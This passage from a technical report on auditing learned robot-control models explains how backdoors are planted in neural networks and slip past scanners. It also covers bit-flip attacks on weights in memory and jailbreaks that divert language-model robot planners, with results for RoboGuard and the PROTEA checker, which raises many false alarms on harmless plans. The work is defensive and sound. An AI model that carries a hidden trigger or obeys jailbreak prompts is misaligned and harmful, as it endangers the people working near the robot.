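The values *gᵢ* and *bᵢ* are random, and training sets only the *wᵢ*. The dishonest firm follows the training procedure exactly but draws the random values from a distribution with a hidden pattern. Adding the secret key to an input then reverses the sign of every cosine and therefore the answer. To tell the patterned values from properly random ones, the client would have to solve problems about lattices (regular grids of points in many dimensions) that cryptographers believe are infeasible to solve. The researchers describe a similar construction for another simple network, under a different assumption.

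A firm could prove that it ran the agreed program on the agreed data and still deliver a backdoored model. To prevent this, the client would also have to check the random numbers used in training, for example by supplying them.

None of this shows that any robot contains such a backdoor. The construction that withstands a full inspection covers networks with one hidden layer and fixed random values, whereas a VLA has many layers, most of them trained. Goldwasser and colleagues call the construction a proof of concept and leave open whether it can survive further training. The signature construction is more general, but the signature must arrive almost exactly as the attacker made it, and a camera would add noise to a printed pattern. Putting the signature in the written instruction would work better, because text arrives unchanged. The proofs do not cover policies that output movements, though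 the signature idea could probably be adapted to them.

If the cryptographic assumptions hold, the theorems rule out any efficient scanner that could certify every possible model as free of backdoors.

*Poisoning-Based Backdoors Are Not Cryptographic* (Kaneko, 2026) shows that an attacker who can only poison the data has much less power. Suppose the attacker influences training only by labelling which examples should trigger the bad behaviour. If *m* labelled examples are enough to teach the model the secret rule, a defender with *m* labelled examples can learn it by running the same training. The attacker therefore cannot teach the model a rule that is too hard for the defender to learn.

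Kaneko tested this on four language models with 10,000 trigger examples. The attacker planted a simple secret rule with 86% to 94% accuracy, and the defender reconstructed it with 85% to 93% accuracy. When the rule was based on a hard cryptographic problem, neither the attacker nor the defender did better than chance. The argument does not apply to attackers who choose the random numbers or edit the weights directly. Kaneko cites work by Draguns and others, who wrote cryptographic functions into the weights of a transformer, the type of network inside most VLAs. The defender also needs representative examples of the trigger, which a warehouse operator who has never seen the backdoor at work does not have.

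### Weights that change in memory

Integrity checks are much more useful against changes made after release. While the robot runs, the VLA's weights are in the computer's working memory. An attacker who can run a program on the same computer can sometimes flip bits there by rapidly accessing neighbouring memory cells. In one common 16-bit format, flipping a single bit can turn a weight of 0.5 into about 1.7 × 10³⁸. Al Nahian and colleagues cite *TBT*, an earlier study by one of their team, which planted a backdoor in a neural network by flipping selected bits.

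An attack that flips bits in a model's weights in memory leaves the file on disk unchanged, so the file's signature remains valid. Secure boot also misses the attack because it finished before the attack began. The robot's computer can check for such changes by hashing the weights in memory, one block at a time, and comparing the results with hashes from the supplier's signed file. Error-correcting memory also repairs most single-bit flips.

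If a complete check of the weights takes ten seconds and the arm executes 50 commands a second, up to 500 commands may come from altered weights before the check detects the change. An attacker with full control of the computer could also switch the check off, so it needs the protection that a conventional audit examines. With those precautions, the check works because any difference from the supplier's file is an error. But if the contractor planted the backdoor, the supplier's file contains it too, so the check finds no difference.

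### Provenance records and bills of materials for AI

A provenance record documents how a model was made, including who collected the data, which model the developer started from and who ran the training. A bill of materials for AI lists parts such as base models, datasets and fine-tuned versions, much as a software bill of materials lists libraries. Official bodies have begun to ask suppliers for this kind of information in their guidance.

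These documents are most useful after somebody has discovered a problem. If the contractor is found to have been dishonest, the operator can look up which robots run a model that the contractor trained. Signed records also make it harder for an outsider to swap a dataset between collection and training. However, the list has to be detailed. In the robots that Al Nahian and colleagues studied, a list that named the language model but not the soft prompt would omit the only part with a backdoor.

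A record can establish which contractor supplied a dataset, but the dataset may still be bad. Records tend to be thinnest for the published model that the supplier started from, and *BadVLA* gives reason to worry about that model.

For ordinary software, an auditor can sometimes rebuild a program from its source code and check that the hashes match. Rebuilding a VLA is expensive because it means repeating the whole training. Parallel calculations also tend to round numbers slightly differently from run to run, so the hashes would probably differ even if nobody had tampered with the model. If the recorded data was poisoned, even a perfect repetition would reproduce the backdoor.

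### Backdoor scanning

Scanners examine the model itself. Many search for a small change that produces the same unusual output when applied to many different inputs, because a backdoor with one trigger and one target leaves this pattern.

Al Nahian and colleagues argue that several triggers weaken the pattern. They planted 20 in one model, and the least effective still scored 98.1%. But they did not run a scanner on their models, and their figures suggest a way to detect the backdoors. With ten triggers, words that were not triggers set off the backdoor in up to 2.5% of cases. If each unfamiliar word had an independent 2.5% chance of doing so, a tester who tried 100 of them would have a 92% chance of setting it off at least once. The real chance could be much lower, because the model may respond to similar words in the same way.

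Kaneko used a scanner, Piccolo, on backdoored language models whose trigger was a set of words that all had to appear together. With up to eight words, the scanner found enough examples to reconstruct the rule, although for three or more words this took about three times as much data as it did with perfect labels. With ten words, most attempts failed. Piccolo was also given the exact sentence that the backdoor would produce, which an auditor would not have.

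The backdoor in *BadVLA* makes the robot's arm drift, so an auditor could not find it by scanning for one fixed output. She might look inside the vision encoder instead. Before the attack, the encoder's vectors for a scene with and without the trigger had a similarity of 0.98, where 1 means the same direction. Afterwards the similarity was 0.21. An auditor with a trusted copy of the original model could place many objects in view and look for a drop of this size. The study did not test this method, which would work only if she happened to try the right object.

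Suppose a scanner finds 80% of the backdoors it is designed to find and never gives a false alarm. A clean scan then reduces the odds of such a backdoor to a fifth of their previous value, but it does not change the odds of a backdoor that the scanner cannot recognise.

Because detection has these limits, Goldwasser and colleagues also consider ways to disable a backdoor without finding it. One way is to add random noise to the input several times and average the model's answers, so that a slight change to the input has little effect. This protects only against changes that are small compared with the noise. Noise strong enough to mask a red mug would also prevent the packing robot from seeing its bottles.

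## Whether a separate safety controller makes the gap harmless

An operator could accept that a learned policy may misread a sign or contain a backdoor, and still see no need to assess it. The packing robot has a separate safety controller, which runs a short program and contains no weights. If an independent body has certified that this controller prevents every hazardous movement, the operator can treat the VLA as untrusted. A wrong output could then delay work or break a few bottles, but it would not injure anyone.

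This protection would have advantages that tests of the model lack. It would work even against a backdoor that no efficient test can find, because the safety controller reacts to the arm's movement whatever caused it. It would also stay valid when the supplier retrains the VLA. The argument depends on three premises:

1. The VLA can hurt people only through hazardous movements.
2. The safety controller detects every such movement and stops it in time.
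3. Neither the VLA nor an intruder can change or bypass the safety controller.

A conventional audit can check whether anyone could change or bypass the safety controller, since that depends on network zones, access rights and protected settings. But what the controller measures and how it responds determine whether it catches everything that could hurt someone.

### Stops, speed limits and force limits

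Functional safety is the discipline of making protective functions, such as an emergency stop, work with a stated reliability. The main standard for industrial robots is ISO 10218. Its 2025 revision incorporated ISO/TS 15066, an earlier specification for robots that share a workspace with people.

A person triggers an emergency stop, usually with a button, while a sensor triggers a protective stop, for instance when somebody opens a gate. The safety controller may cut the power at once or after braking the arm. After some protective stops the motors keep their power, and the controller intervenes only if the arm moves again.

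Each safety function has a performance level from a to e, which limits how often it may fail dangerously. At level d, a function must average less than one dangerous failure per million hours, or about one in 114 years of continuous operation. At level c, the limit is three. IBF Solutions' *The new standards for industrial robots* gives level d as the default for a protective stop and for the reduced-speed function, which holds the robot to 250 millimetres a second or less. The default for an emergency stop is level c. Designers may choose other levels after a more thorough risk assessment.

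Hartmann, Hamříková and colleagues (2026) explain in *Evolution of Safety Requirements in Industrial Robotics* that the 2025 edition requires only level b for very weak robots, those whose arm weighs no more than 10 kilograms, exerts at most 50 newtons and moves no faster than 250 millimetres a second.

A performance level describes how reliably a safety function works, not whether the function is sufficient. A level d speed limit will almost always hold the arm to 250 millimetres a second, but that may not prevent harm if the arm is carrying an open bottle of acid.

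Power and force limiting allows the robot to touch people but keeps the contact too gentle to injure them. *Reactive and Safety-Aware Path Replanning for Collaborative Applications* (2025) explains it as a cap on the energy that a collision transfers, which engineers convert into a speed limit:

v_max = F_max / √(k × μ)

Here *F_max* is the greatest force allowed on the body part, *k* is the body part's stiffness when modelled as a spring, and *μ* combines the effective masses of the robot and the body part. A heavier load increases *μ* and so lowers the permitted speed. According to Hartmann and colleagues, ISO 10218 now contains force and pressure limits for 29 regions of the body. The limits distinguish between clamping a hand against a table and pushing an arm aside. The company that installs the robot has to measure these forces and pressures on the finished application.

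### A stopping-distance example

Separation monitoring is meant to prevent any contact. *Data-Driven Configuration of Protective Separation Zones in Collaborative Robot Cells* (2026) describes robot cells in which a laser scanner monitors two fields around the robot. The arm runs at full speed while the outer field is empty, slows steadily as a person comes closer, and stops when the person enters the inner field.

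The arm has to begin stopping early enough to be still before the person reaches it. The required distance is

S = v_h × (T_r + T_s) + v_r × T_r + v_r² / (2a) + C

The person walks towards the robot at speed *v_h* during the system's reaction time *T_r* and the arm's braking time *T_s*. The arm approaches at speed *v_r* until the brakes act, then slows at rate *a*. The margin *C* allows for measurement errors and for a hand that reaches ahead of the body.

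*Embedding ISO 10218 Safety Compliance in Robots via Control Barrier Functions* (Parma, Tonola and colleagues, 2026) uses a walking speed of 1.6 metres a second, a reaction time of 0.15 seconds, a braking deceleration of 2.5 metres per second squared and a margin of 0.25 metres. At that deceleration, an arm moving at 1 metre a second needs 0.4 seconds to brake. The table gives the distances for this arm and for one at the reduced speed.

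| Part of the distance | Arm at 1 m/s | Arm at 0.25 m/s |
|---|---|---|
| Person walks towards the arm | 0.88 m | 0.40 m |
| Arm moves before the brakes act | 0.15 m | 0.04 m |
| Arm moves while braking | 0.20 m | 0.01 m |
| Margin | 0.25 m | 0.25 m |
| Total | 1.48 m | 0.70 m |

The calculation doesn't depend on why the arm is moving, so it applies equally to a good VLA and to one with a backdoor. It does depend on the assumed walking speed, which accounts for more than half of the total in both columns. *Distributed Virtual Model Control for Scalable Human-Robot Collaboration in Shared Workspace* (2026) assumes 0.8 metres a second because its workspace is small. With that value, the faster arm would need only 1.04 metres. If somebody walked in at 1.6 metres a second, an arm set to that distance would begin to stop when they were already 44 centimetres too close.

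### Control barrier functions and simple back-up controllers

A safety controller can also correct a dangerous command without stopping the robot. One method uses a control barrier function, a quantity *h* that is positive while the robot is safe and zero at the limit. Parma and colleagues predict the smallest distance that would separate the person and the arm if the arm braked now, and subtract the required margin *C* to get *h*. The controller allows only commands that satisfy

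dh/dt ≥ −γh

The left side is how fast *h* is changing, and *γ* is a positive number the designer chooses. If *γ* is 2 per second and *h* is 0.5 metres, *h* may shrink by at most 1 metre a second. At 0.05 metres the most it may shrink is 0.1 metres a second, and at zero it may not shrink at all. The arm can therefore approach the limit but not cross it. If the requested command breaks the condition, the controller looks for the closest command that satisfies it.

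Such filters can sit between a VLA and the motors. *Your Model Already Knows* (2026) cites one by Hu and colleagues that keeps a VLA's movements free of collisions, and one by Brunke and colleagues that also enforces constraints based on what objects are. Neither requires changing the policy.

When no command satisfies every constraint, the controller designed by Parma and colleagues brakes as hard as the motors allow. This resembles an arrangement called Simplex, in which a complex controller normally runs the robot and a simple, verified one can take over. Before each command, a monitor checks whether the simple controller could still bring the robot to a safe state afterwards. If not, the simple controller takes over immediately. Engineers have to verify the monitor and the simple controller but can leave the complex one unverified.

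The guarantee holds only if its assumptions do. In a test with a real arm, Parma and colleagues found that the arm sometimes kept moving toward a person who was already too close, because it couldn't reverse at once. They suggest a larger margin. Their software also failed to find an answer within its two-millisecond deadline in 0.0004% of cycles, or about once every eight minutes on average at 500 cycles a second, and reused the previous command. A mathematical proof about barrier functions is therefore not yet evidence that a particular controller would earn level d.

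### Harm within the limits

The premise that a VLA can hurt people only through hazardous movements is the weakest of the three. *PROTEA* (Altaweel, Al Nahian and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a robot that pours bleach into a cup, moves the cup to a table and later serves coffee in it. Each movement could be slow, gentle and well away from people, as could the mixing of bleach and ammonia in Robocurve's tests. A controller that measures speed, force and distance does not measure what is in the cup.

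The packing robot could do something similar by putting drain cleaner in a box meant for fruit juice. The harm would occur days later in a customer's kitchen, outside any protective field.

A wrong pick can also make the force limits unsuitable. Suppose the installer calculated the permitted force for smooth plastic bottles, and the VLA picks up a kitchen knife left in the bin. The same force on a much smaller area produces far more pressure, and IBF Solutions notes that pressure limits matter most for sharp edges on tools and workpieces. No reading would exceed its limit, but the limit would be wrong for the knife. Hartmann and colleagues note that the 2025 edition drops the term "collaborative robot" and refers to collaborative applications instead, because the robot alone does not determine whether people are safe.

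An operator can prevent some of these harms with simple rules. If the controller lets the gripper open only above the bin or the box, the arm cannot drop a carton in a walkway. If the warehouse stores knives and chemicals elsewhere, the VLA cannot pick them up. Such rules suit a robot with one narrow job much better than they suit a household robot, which is supposed to handle knives and cleaning products.

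### Safety functions that use learned perception

A laser scanner measures distances without recognising anything, so it stops the arm for a trolley as readily as for a person. Cameras can tell the two apart, which avoids unnecessary stops. Parma and colleagues used a camera whose software locates 18 points on the human body, and a radar-based sensor to double-check the person's position. They note that certified systems for tracking people have begun to appear since a 2022 technical specification for vision-based protective devices.

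Software that finds body points in an image normally relies on a trained neural network, so it can miss a person in an unusual posture or in poor light, much as a VLA can miss a bottle. If people approach the packing robot 20 times a day and the detector misses one approach in 10,000, it misses someone once every 500 days. That is about 83 misses per million hours, compared with less than one failure for a performance level d function. The comparison is rough because performance levels mainly concern control system faults rather than recognition errors. A second sensor of a different type helps a great deal if the two seldom fail together.

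An operator who relies on such a detector still has to assess a learned model. The detector is easier to assess than the VLA because it only reports whether a person is present and where, while the VLA selects from countless possible movements.

The same applies to constraints that depend on what objects are. A filter that keeps a cup of water away from a laptop has to recognise both objects first. Popular Science reports that Nvidia is working on chips that would interpret a humanoid's surroundings and stop it when conditions are unsafe. These chips would presumably also depend on learned perception.

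### A stop that makes the robot fall

Stopping protects people only if the stopped robot is safe. This is usually true of an arm bolted to the floor, since brakes can hold its joints without power. Hartmann and colleagues report that ISO 10218 now explicitly requires an arm to stay in a safe position after a power failure.

A humanoid robot needs its motors running to stay upright. According to Popular Science, some humanoids weigh nearly 90 kilograms, and the German company Neura Robotics is reportedly designing its robots to fold in on themselves if they can no longer balance. Folding should be safer than toppling, but it could still hurt someone standing very close.

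The alternative is to take control away from the learned policy without cutting the power. *ARC-2* (Eide and Holt, 2026), a company's draft proposal for governing autonomous robots, separates withdrawing a system's authority from physically stopping it. A humanoid could abandon its task and sit down before switching off. But the back-up controller would have to balance a moving body, possibly while it carries a load, and developers often train that skill too. The Simplex arrangement is much less appealing if the back-up is another learned policy.

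Many humanoids will also work outside the settings ISO 10218 was written for. The scope of ISO's *Robotics* (2025) excludes consumer products and service robots in places open to the public.

### The cost of frequent stops

Too many safe stops can still cause trouble. Parma and colleagues simulated just over four hours of pick-and-place work, using recorded movements of a person near the robot. With conventional separation monitoring, the arm averaged 15% of its planned speed and completed 41 rounds. With a barrier function that mainly adjusted its speed along the path, the arm completed 789 rounds. With another version that let it leave the path freely, the arm completed 994, but it reached only 63% of its intended positions and swung into the person's workspace.

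An operator who faces such losses has an incentive to shrink the protective field or assume a lower walking speed. The simulation measures that incentive, not how often operators act on it. The committee that revised the standard does appear to have been concerned about misuse. Hartmann and colleagues mention new guidance on preventing people from bypassing safeguards at loading stations. A committee member writing for IBF Solutions says a new "normal stop" is partly meant to reduce misuse of the emergency stop.

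Operators also have legitimate reasons to change the settings. *Data-Driven Configuration of Protective Separation Zones in Collaborative Robot Cells* proposes new zones based on where people actually walk, and compares them with the old ones by cost, cycle time and use of space. The 2025 standard requires checksums for safety settings, which let an auditor detect an unauthorised change but don't show whether an authorised one was wise.

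The VLA's quality matters even if the safety controller catches every dangerous movement. A VLA that often reaches towards people will trigger more stops than one that rarely does, which gives the operator more reason to loosen the safety limits.

### Checkers that judge meaning

Some researchers add a checker that examines what a plan would accomplish as well as how the robot would move. *Safety Guardrails for LLM-Enabled Robots* (Ravichandran, Robey and colleagues, 2025) describes one called RoboGuard, built for robots with a language-model planner. A separate language model, which never sees the user's request, receives general rules such as "do not harm people" and a map of the objects and places around the robot. It turns each rule into a precise constraint, for example that the robot must not go to the area where a person is standing. Ordinary software then compares the plan with the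 constraints and replaces the plan if it breaks one.

The team tested RoboGuard with 70 harmful requests, including blocking an emergency exit and knocking a shelf onto somebody, each in three simulated environments. The table shows the percentage that produced an unsafe plan.

| How the attacker made the request | Without RoboGuard | With RoboGuard |
|---|---|---|
| Plain request | 1.3 | 0.2 |
| Fixed jailbreak template | 82.3 | 0.9 |
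| RoboPAIR, prepared in advance | 92.3 | 2.3 |
| RoboPAIR, with full view of RoboGuard | Not tested | 5.2 |

On a real wheeled robot, RoboPAIR succeeded with all 35 harmful requests when RoboGuard was off and with none when it was on. The robot also completed all ten safe tasks with RoboGuard on. But ten tasks are too few to estimate the false-alarm rate well, because a checker that wrongly blocked one safe plan in ten would still have about a one-in-three chance of approving all ten.

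Ravichandran and colleagues prove that the second stage always returns a plan that satisfies the constraints. The remaining failures arose because the language model had written the wrong constraints. Some tests required it to recognise that a hammer can be a weapon. When the researchers stopped the model from reasoning step by step, the rate of successful attacks in one set of environments rose from 4.3% to 12.8%. RoboGuard also needs an accurate map. In one trial, it reasonably imposed no constraint about people until the robot had found a person, but this would not have protected anyone the robot failed to detect.

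PROTEA, presented at the robotics conference IROS in 2026, checks plans one step at a time. It first removes irrelevant objects from the description of the scene. For each step, a language model then judges whether the action is harmful, given the earlier steps and the current state of the objects. If the action passes, a second call to the model updates that state. For example, after a step that puts bleach in a cup, the updated state should record that the cup contains bleach, so the model can flag a later step that pours coffee into it.

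Altaweel and colleagues tested this on a mix of harmless household plans and plans with harmful actions inserted. They started from 750 ordinary plans and wrote 91 harmful behaviours. In the hardest cases, at least five harmless steps separated the harmful ones. The table compares PROTEA with showing the model the whole plan at once. A missed danger is a harmful plan that the model accepted, and the false-alarm columns give the share of alarms raised on harmless plans. All figures are percentages.

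| Model | Missed dangers, whole plan | Missed dangers, PROTEA | False alarms, whole plan | False alarms, PROTEA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 6.0 | 7.6 | 9.8 | 19.3 |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 14.5 | 14.4 | 3.7 | 24.6 |
| Grok-3-mini | 4.5 | 5.4 | 7.1 | 31.1 |

For these models, checking each step separately barely changed the number of missed dangers. It roughly doubled the share of false alarms for GPT-4o-mini and more than quadrupled it for the other two. The models objected to harmless actions such as throwing away clean towels. PROTEA did help three other models, which had missed between 21% and 49% of harmful plans when shown the whole plan at once. One of its developers told Popular Science that it is "reasonably accurate", which is a fair description for some models but an overstatement for others. The models are well behind the best of 2026, so a newer one might do better.

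False alarms would be a bigger problem in a workplace, where harmful plans are much rarer than in the test. Suppose a checker catches 95% of harmful plans and wrongly stops 5% of harmless ones, and one plan in 1,000 is harmful. Out of 10,000 plans, it would catch nine or ten of the ten harmful ones and stop about 500 harmless ones. About 98% of its alarms would be false, and staff may soon approve every plan without reading it.

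The researchers also had a real robot throw away a container of medicine. This showed that a robot can carry out such a plan, but not that PROTEA would stop a real robot from doing so.

Neither checker would help much with the packing robot, because both need a plan in words or symbols and the robot's VLA outputs only movements. A checker could pass the instruction "Put the blue bottle in the box" because it has no way to detect that the arm is about to pick up drain cleaner. Feng and colleagues point out that harmless wording can still lead to a hazardous action, and they recommend checking both the meaning of an action and its physical feasibility, with hardware safeguards underneath.

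### Which hazards remain for the model audit

A good safety controller makes the model audit smaller, and how much smaller depends on the hazard.

| Hazard | What the safety controller can do | What the model audit still has to examine |
|---|---|---|
| Arm hits somebody or leaves its workspace | Prevent it or keep the contact gentle, if sensors, limits and stopping distances are right | How often the VLA provokes a stop |
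| Gripper drops an item | Prevent drops outside permitted areas | Drops and breakages inside them |
| Gripper holds something sharp or unusually heavy | Little, if the limits assume ordinary items | Whether the VLA picks up items outside its approved range |
| Wrong or dangerous product goes into the box | Nothing | How often this happens, including with misleading labels |
| Learned detector misses a person | Nothing, unless another sensor detects the person | The detector, as a separate model |
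| Humanoid falls after a stop | Possibly cause the fall | Any learned policy that keeps the robot upright |

For a packing robot with a laser scanner and well-chosen limits, an assessor doesn't need to search for every sticker or backdoor that could make the arm swing at a packer. She can spend that time on wrong picks, which the safety controller cannot detect. For a humanoid that works in a home, almost every row of the table applies, and the safety controller saves the assessor far less work.

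## How to test a learned policy and what the results can prove

A safety controller cannot detect that the packing robot has put drain cleaner in a box meant for fruit juice. To find out how often this happens, an assessor has to run the VLA in many situations and count the failures. Her conclusions depend on how many trials she ran and how she chose them.

### Designing the trials

She first writes down the operating conditions, which are the places, tasks, objects, people and limits for which the operator wants to approve the robot. For the packing robot, these might be one station with its lamps on, a list of 400 products, and instructions that follow the fleet manager's template.

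She then defines the unacceptable outcomes precisely enough for two people to score the same recording the same way. "Unsafe handling" is too vague, so she writes "When the arm returns to its starting position, the box contains an item that the customer did not order." *Towards Safe World Models* (2026) recommends that a safety test also state how long the exposure lasts, who or what may intervene, what counts as a recovery, and which version of the model ran. If the team makes these choices after the trials, it can dismiss an awkward failure as outside the test conditions.

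The assessor must next choose what to vary, such as the product, its position, its neighbours in the bin, the light or the camera angle. *A Practical Recipe Towards Improving Sim-and-Real Correlation for VLA Evaluation* (2026) tested five VLAs on nine tabletop tasks with real arms. Unfamiliar objects hurt performance most, followed by changes of layout, while lighting, image quality and wording mattered less. An assessor with limited time could therefore concentrate on new products. She should also keep some test objects secret. *SO-101 Bench* (Hickok, 2026), a set of simulated tests for a cheap robot arm, withholds 37 of its 138 objects so that developers cannot train on them.

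In ordinary trials, the assessor draws situations at random from the operating conditions. In adversarial trials, testers try to cause a failure with signs, stickers or unusual objects. Testers can run thousands of trials of both kinds in simulation without breaking bottles. The assessor then repeats a random selection of these trials, along with the worst cases, at the real packing station.

Each trial needs more than one score, because a robot can complete its task and still do harm. *MANIGUARD* (Peng, Wang and colleagues, 2026) gave each of 200 simulated household tasks a safety rule separate from the goal. Software checked the rule at every step, using the simulator's record of positions and contacts. Between 6% and 21% of successful runs broke the rule. The packing robot would do the same if it knocked one bottle onto the floor and then put the right one in the box.

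A robot can also appear safe by doing nothing. Before Peng and colleagues trained the VLA π0.5 further on safe demonstrations, it engaged with the task's objects in 41% of runs and broke the rule in 54% of those. Afterwards it engaged in 84% of runs and broke the rule in 21% of those. The model had become much safer when it acted, but its violation rate over all runs fell only from about 22% to about 18% because it acted more often. An assessor should therefore count attempts, completed tasks, harms and refusals separately, and report harms both per run and per attempt.

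### How many trials a comparison needs

Robot tests are often too small for the conclusions people draw from them. *RoboLab* (2026) calculates that with ten trials and a success rate near 50%, the 95% confidence interval extends about 30 percentage points either way. With 100 trials, it still extends about ten points. According to Gao and colleagues, a test needs about 356 independent trials per policy to distinguish a 60% success rate from a 70% one, at 5% significance and with an 80% chance of detecting the difference. The packing robot makes that many picks in a little over a third of a day, but a laboratory that resets the scene by hand may need a week. *Learning Dexterous Manipulation* (2026) repeats a warning that many robotics papers may be measuring statistical noise.

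Sequential tests can save trials when the assessor only wants to know which of two models is better. She checks the evidence as it arrives, using rules that account for repeated checks, and stops once it is strong enough. *Beyond Binary Success* (2026) extends this method to graded scores, which can give partial credit when a robot grasps the right bottle but then drops it. *Learning Dexterous Manipulation* cites a difference that took 80 pass-or-fail trials to establish but only 18 with a continuous score. Partial credit helps less with a rare harm, because nearly every trial gets the same score.

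### What zero failures can show

Serious failures should be so rare that a test may contain none. If each trial fails independently with probability *p*, the chance of *n* trials without a failure is

(1 − p)ⁿ

The 95% upper bound on the failure rate is the value of *p* at which a clean result would have only a 5% chance:

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05

Taking logarithms gives n × ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05, which is about −3. For small *p*, ln(1 − p) is close to −p, so

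p ≈ 3/n

| Trials without a failure | Failure rate that the result still allows | Wrong picks at 1,000 a day |
|---|---|---|
| 30 | 9.5% | 95 a day |
| 300 | 1% | 10 a day |
| 3,000 | 0.1% | 1 a day |
| 30,000 | 0.01% | 1 every ten days |

Even 300 trials without a failure cannot rule out ten wrong picks a day. The true failure rate may be far lower, but only more trials could show that. A few failures raise the upper bound on the failure rate without making the test useless. For n trials, the bound is about 4.7/n with one failure and 7.8/n with three, which is 1.6% and 2.6% for 300 trials.

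A model that fails in 1% of picks has about a one-in-20 chance of completing 300 trials without a failure. If its supplier ran the test 14 times, it would have an even chance of getting at least one clean result to show customers. The assessor should therefore set the number of trials in advance and ask for the results of every test, including abandoned ones.

For failures that can happen at any moment, testers count hours instead of trials. If failures occur at a constant rate *λ*, the chance of none in *T* hours is e^(−λT), so *T* failure-free hours give a 95% upper bound on *λ* of about 3/T. Supporting a rate of at most one failure per million hours, the limit for a safety function at performance level d, therefore takes about three million failure-free hours. One robot working around the clock would need about 342 years. A thousand identical robots could do it in 125 days, provided that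 they worked in representative conditions, nobody changed the model and somebody noticed every failure.

### When the bound does not hold

The formula assumes independent trials, and robot trials often affect one another. *HolidayFactory 1.0* (2026), a benchmark in which a simulated robot does one job after another without a reset, points out that each job starts from the state that earlier jobs left behind. Its statistics must therefore use whole runs as the unit or allow for the dependence. A common rough correction divides the number of trials by

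1 + (m − 1)ρ

where *m* is the number of trials per run and *ρ*, between 0 and 1, measures how alike the trials within a run are. For ten runs of 30 picks and a *ρ* of 0.2, the divisor is 6.8. The 300 picks then provide about as much evidence as 44 independent ones, and the bound rises from 1% to about 7%.

What counts as a trial also depends on the claim. According to *Learning Dexterous Manipulation*, support for a claim about unseen objects depends on the number of objects tested, not the number of attempts. If the 300 clean picks involved only 20 products, and the VLA always succeeds or always fails on a given product, the assessor has only 20 trials, and the robot could still fail on up to 14% of other products.

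The bound also applies only to the mix of situations in the test. For example, the VLA might fail in 0.1% of picks in bright light and 10% in shadow. At 1,000 picks a day, it would fail about six times a day if 5% of picks were in shadow. If the operator moved the shelves and half the picks were in shadow, it would fail about 50 times a day, even though its weights hadn't changed.

An attacker deliberately changes which scenes the robot sees. A particular sign might appear in one ordinary scene out of a million, so a random test would almost certainly miss it, but if the attacker sticks it to the wall behind the bin, it appears in every image. Random trials estimate the average failure rate over ordinary scenes, so no number of them puts a useful limit on the failure rate in the worst scene, which is the one an attacker looks for.

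### Measuring what an attacker can do

An adversarial result means little without a description of the attacker. For every attack in their survey, Liu and colleagues record what access it required and whether anyone tried it on a physical system. An assessor should also record what the testers were allowed to change and how much effort they spent. A useful report might read: "Two testers had the policy's weights and were allowed to place one sheet of paper in the camera's view. After five days of work, they diverted 12 of 50 picks."

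A report that testers failed to divert a robot arm could mean that someone held up ten handwritten signs, or that a skilled team with the model's weights spent two weeks searching for an input that worked. Only the second result is much evidence that a determined attacker would also fail, and a stronger team might still succeed. A failed attack is usually more informative if the testers had the weights, because the weights make such inputs easier to find.

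Testers should use one set of trials to find the most effective attack and a new set to measure its success rate. Suppose they try 100 signs ten times each, and every sign has a true success rate of 10% at diverting picks. There is about a 72% chance that at least one sign will succeed four or more times out of ten by luck. If the testers reported that sign's score, they would make the attack look at least four times as effective as it is.

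### Searching for rare failures

Random sampling gives an unbiased estimate of the failure rate, but it can easily miss a rare problem, just as it can miss a backdoor's trigger. For example, the VLA might fail only when a transparent bottle lies behind a grey one.

For scenario coverage, the assessor lists factors that might matter, such as the object, lighting and camera angle, and deliberately tests combinations of them. Five factors with four settings each give 1,024 combinations. Instead of testing them all, she can choose 16 in which every pair of settings from different factors occurs at least once. Those 16 would include a transparent bottle in deep shadow, but might miss a failure that also requires a tilted camera. Either approach covers only the factors she listed.

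Adaptive search uses the result of each trial to choose the next. If the robot succeeds in bright light and fails in near darkness, the next trial uses a light level in between. *ROBOGATE* (2026) concentrates simulated trials in this way near the boundary between success and failure, varying properties such as an object's mass and friction, to map the whole boundary. Other methods search for the single worst case, which is more useful for judging an attack but less useful to an operator deciding where to set the robot's limits.

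The share of failures in a coverage test or an adaptive search is not the failure rate in ordinary work, because the assessor has deliberately chosen difficult cases. She can correct for this if she knows how common each situation is:

overall failure rate = w₁p₁ + w₂p₂ + … + wₖpₖ

Here *wᵢ* is the share of ordinary picks in situation *i*, and *pᵢ* is the failure rate there. If 50 of 500 trials fail in a situation that makes up one pick in 1,000, that situation adds 0.01 percentage points to the overall failure rate, or one wrong pick every ten days. The shares must come from records of real work, and they are often less certain than the test results.

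### Formal verification

Formal verification tries to replace samples with a proof. In *Scaling Neural Network Verification with Tensor Parallelism and Fully Sharded Data Parallelism*, Vorobyov and Ilyushin (2026) write the statement to prove as

for every x in X, ψ(f(x)) is true

The network is *f*, the set of permitted inputs is *X*, and the required property is *ψ*. Often *X* contains every image that differs from one photograph by at most a small amount per pixel, and *ψ* is that *f* gives them all the same label.

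A verifier cannot test every image, so it calculates a range that must contain the output. This range can be wider than the true one, as Vorobyov and Ilyushin illustrate with two inputs, x₁ and x₂, each between −1 and 1. One layer computes y₁ = x₁ + x₂ and y₂ = x₁ − x₂, and the next computes z = y₁ + y₂. Since z equals 2x₁, it lies between −2 and 2. A simple verifier that treats y₁ and y₂ as unrelated calculates a range of −2 to 2 for each, and therefore −4 to 4 for z. It cannot confirm a requirement that z stay below 3, even though z always meets it.

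Better methods track how the values depend on one another. If the range is still too wide, a complete verifier splits the problem into smaller cases and checks each one. In theory this always gives an answer, but the number of cases can grow exponentially with the size of the network.

An annual competition shows what the best tools attempt. Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues (2026), in *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)*, describe test problems that include the following:

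| Network | Parameters | What the tools had to prove or disprove |
|---|---|---|
| Aircraft collision avoidance | 13,000 | Properties of the output over ranges of five inputs |
| Small vision transformers | 68,000–76,000 | Same label if each pixel value changes by at most 1/255 of its range |
| Indoor object recognition | 466,000–7.4 million | Same label if the camera moves by about 0.01 millimetres or turns by a tiny angle |
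| VGGNet-16, an image classifier | 138 million | Same label after changes to between one pixel and all of them |

*OpenVLA* has about 50 times as many parameters as the largest of these networks. The vision transformers are closer to a VLA in design, but their developers cut them to two or three layers to make verification feasible, and the smaller transformers label only about 60% of images correctly. A camera bracket in a warehouse could easily slip by a hundred times the distance in the third row.

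Besides size, many layers and more complicated functions make a network harder to verify, because its calculated output ranges become harder to keep narrow. Vorobyov and Ilyushin calculated these ranges for a network with about a billion weights, but it had only one hidden layer. The calculation used about 27 gigabytes of memory on one graphics card, for roughly 4 gigabytes of weights. Even on six image classifiers trained to be verifiable, the competition's winning tool produced no answer within 1,000 seconds for 5% of 60,000 questions.

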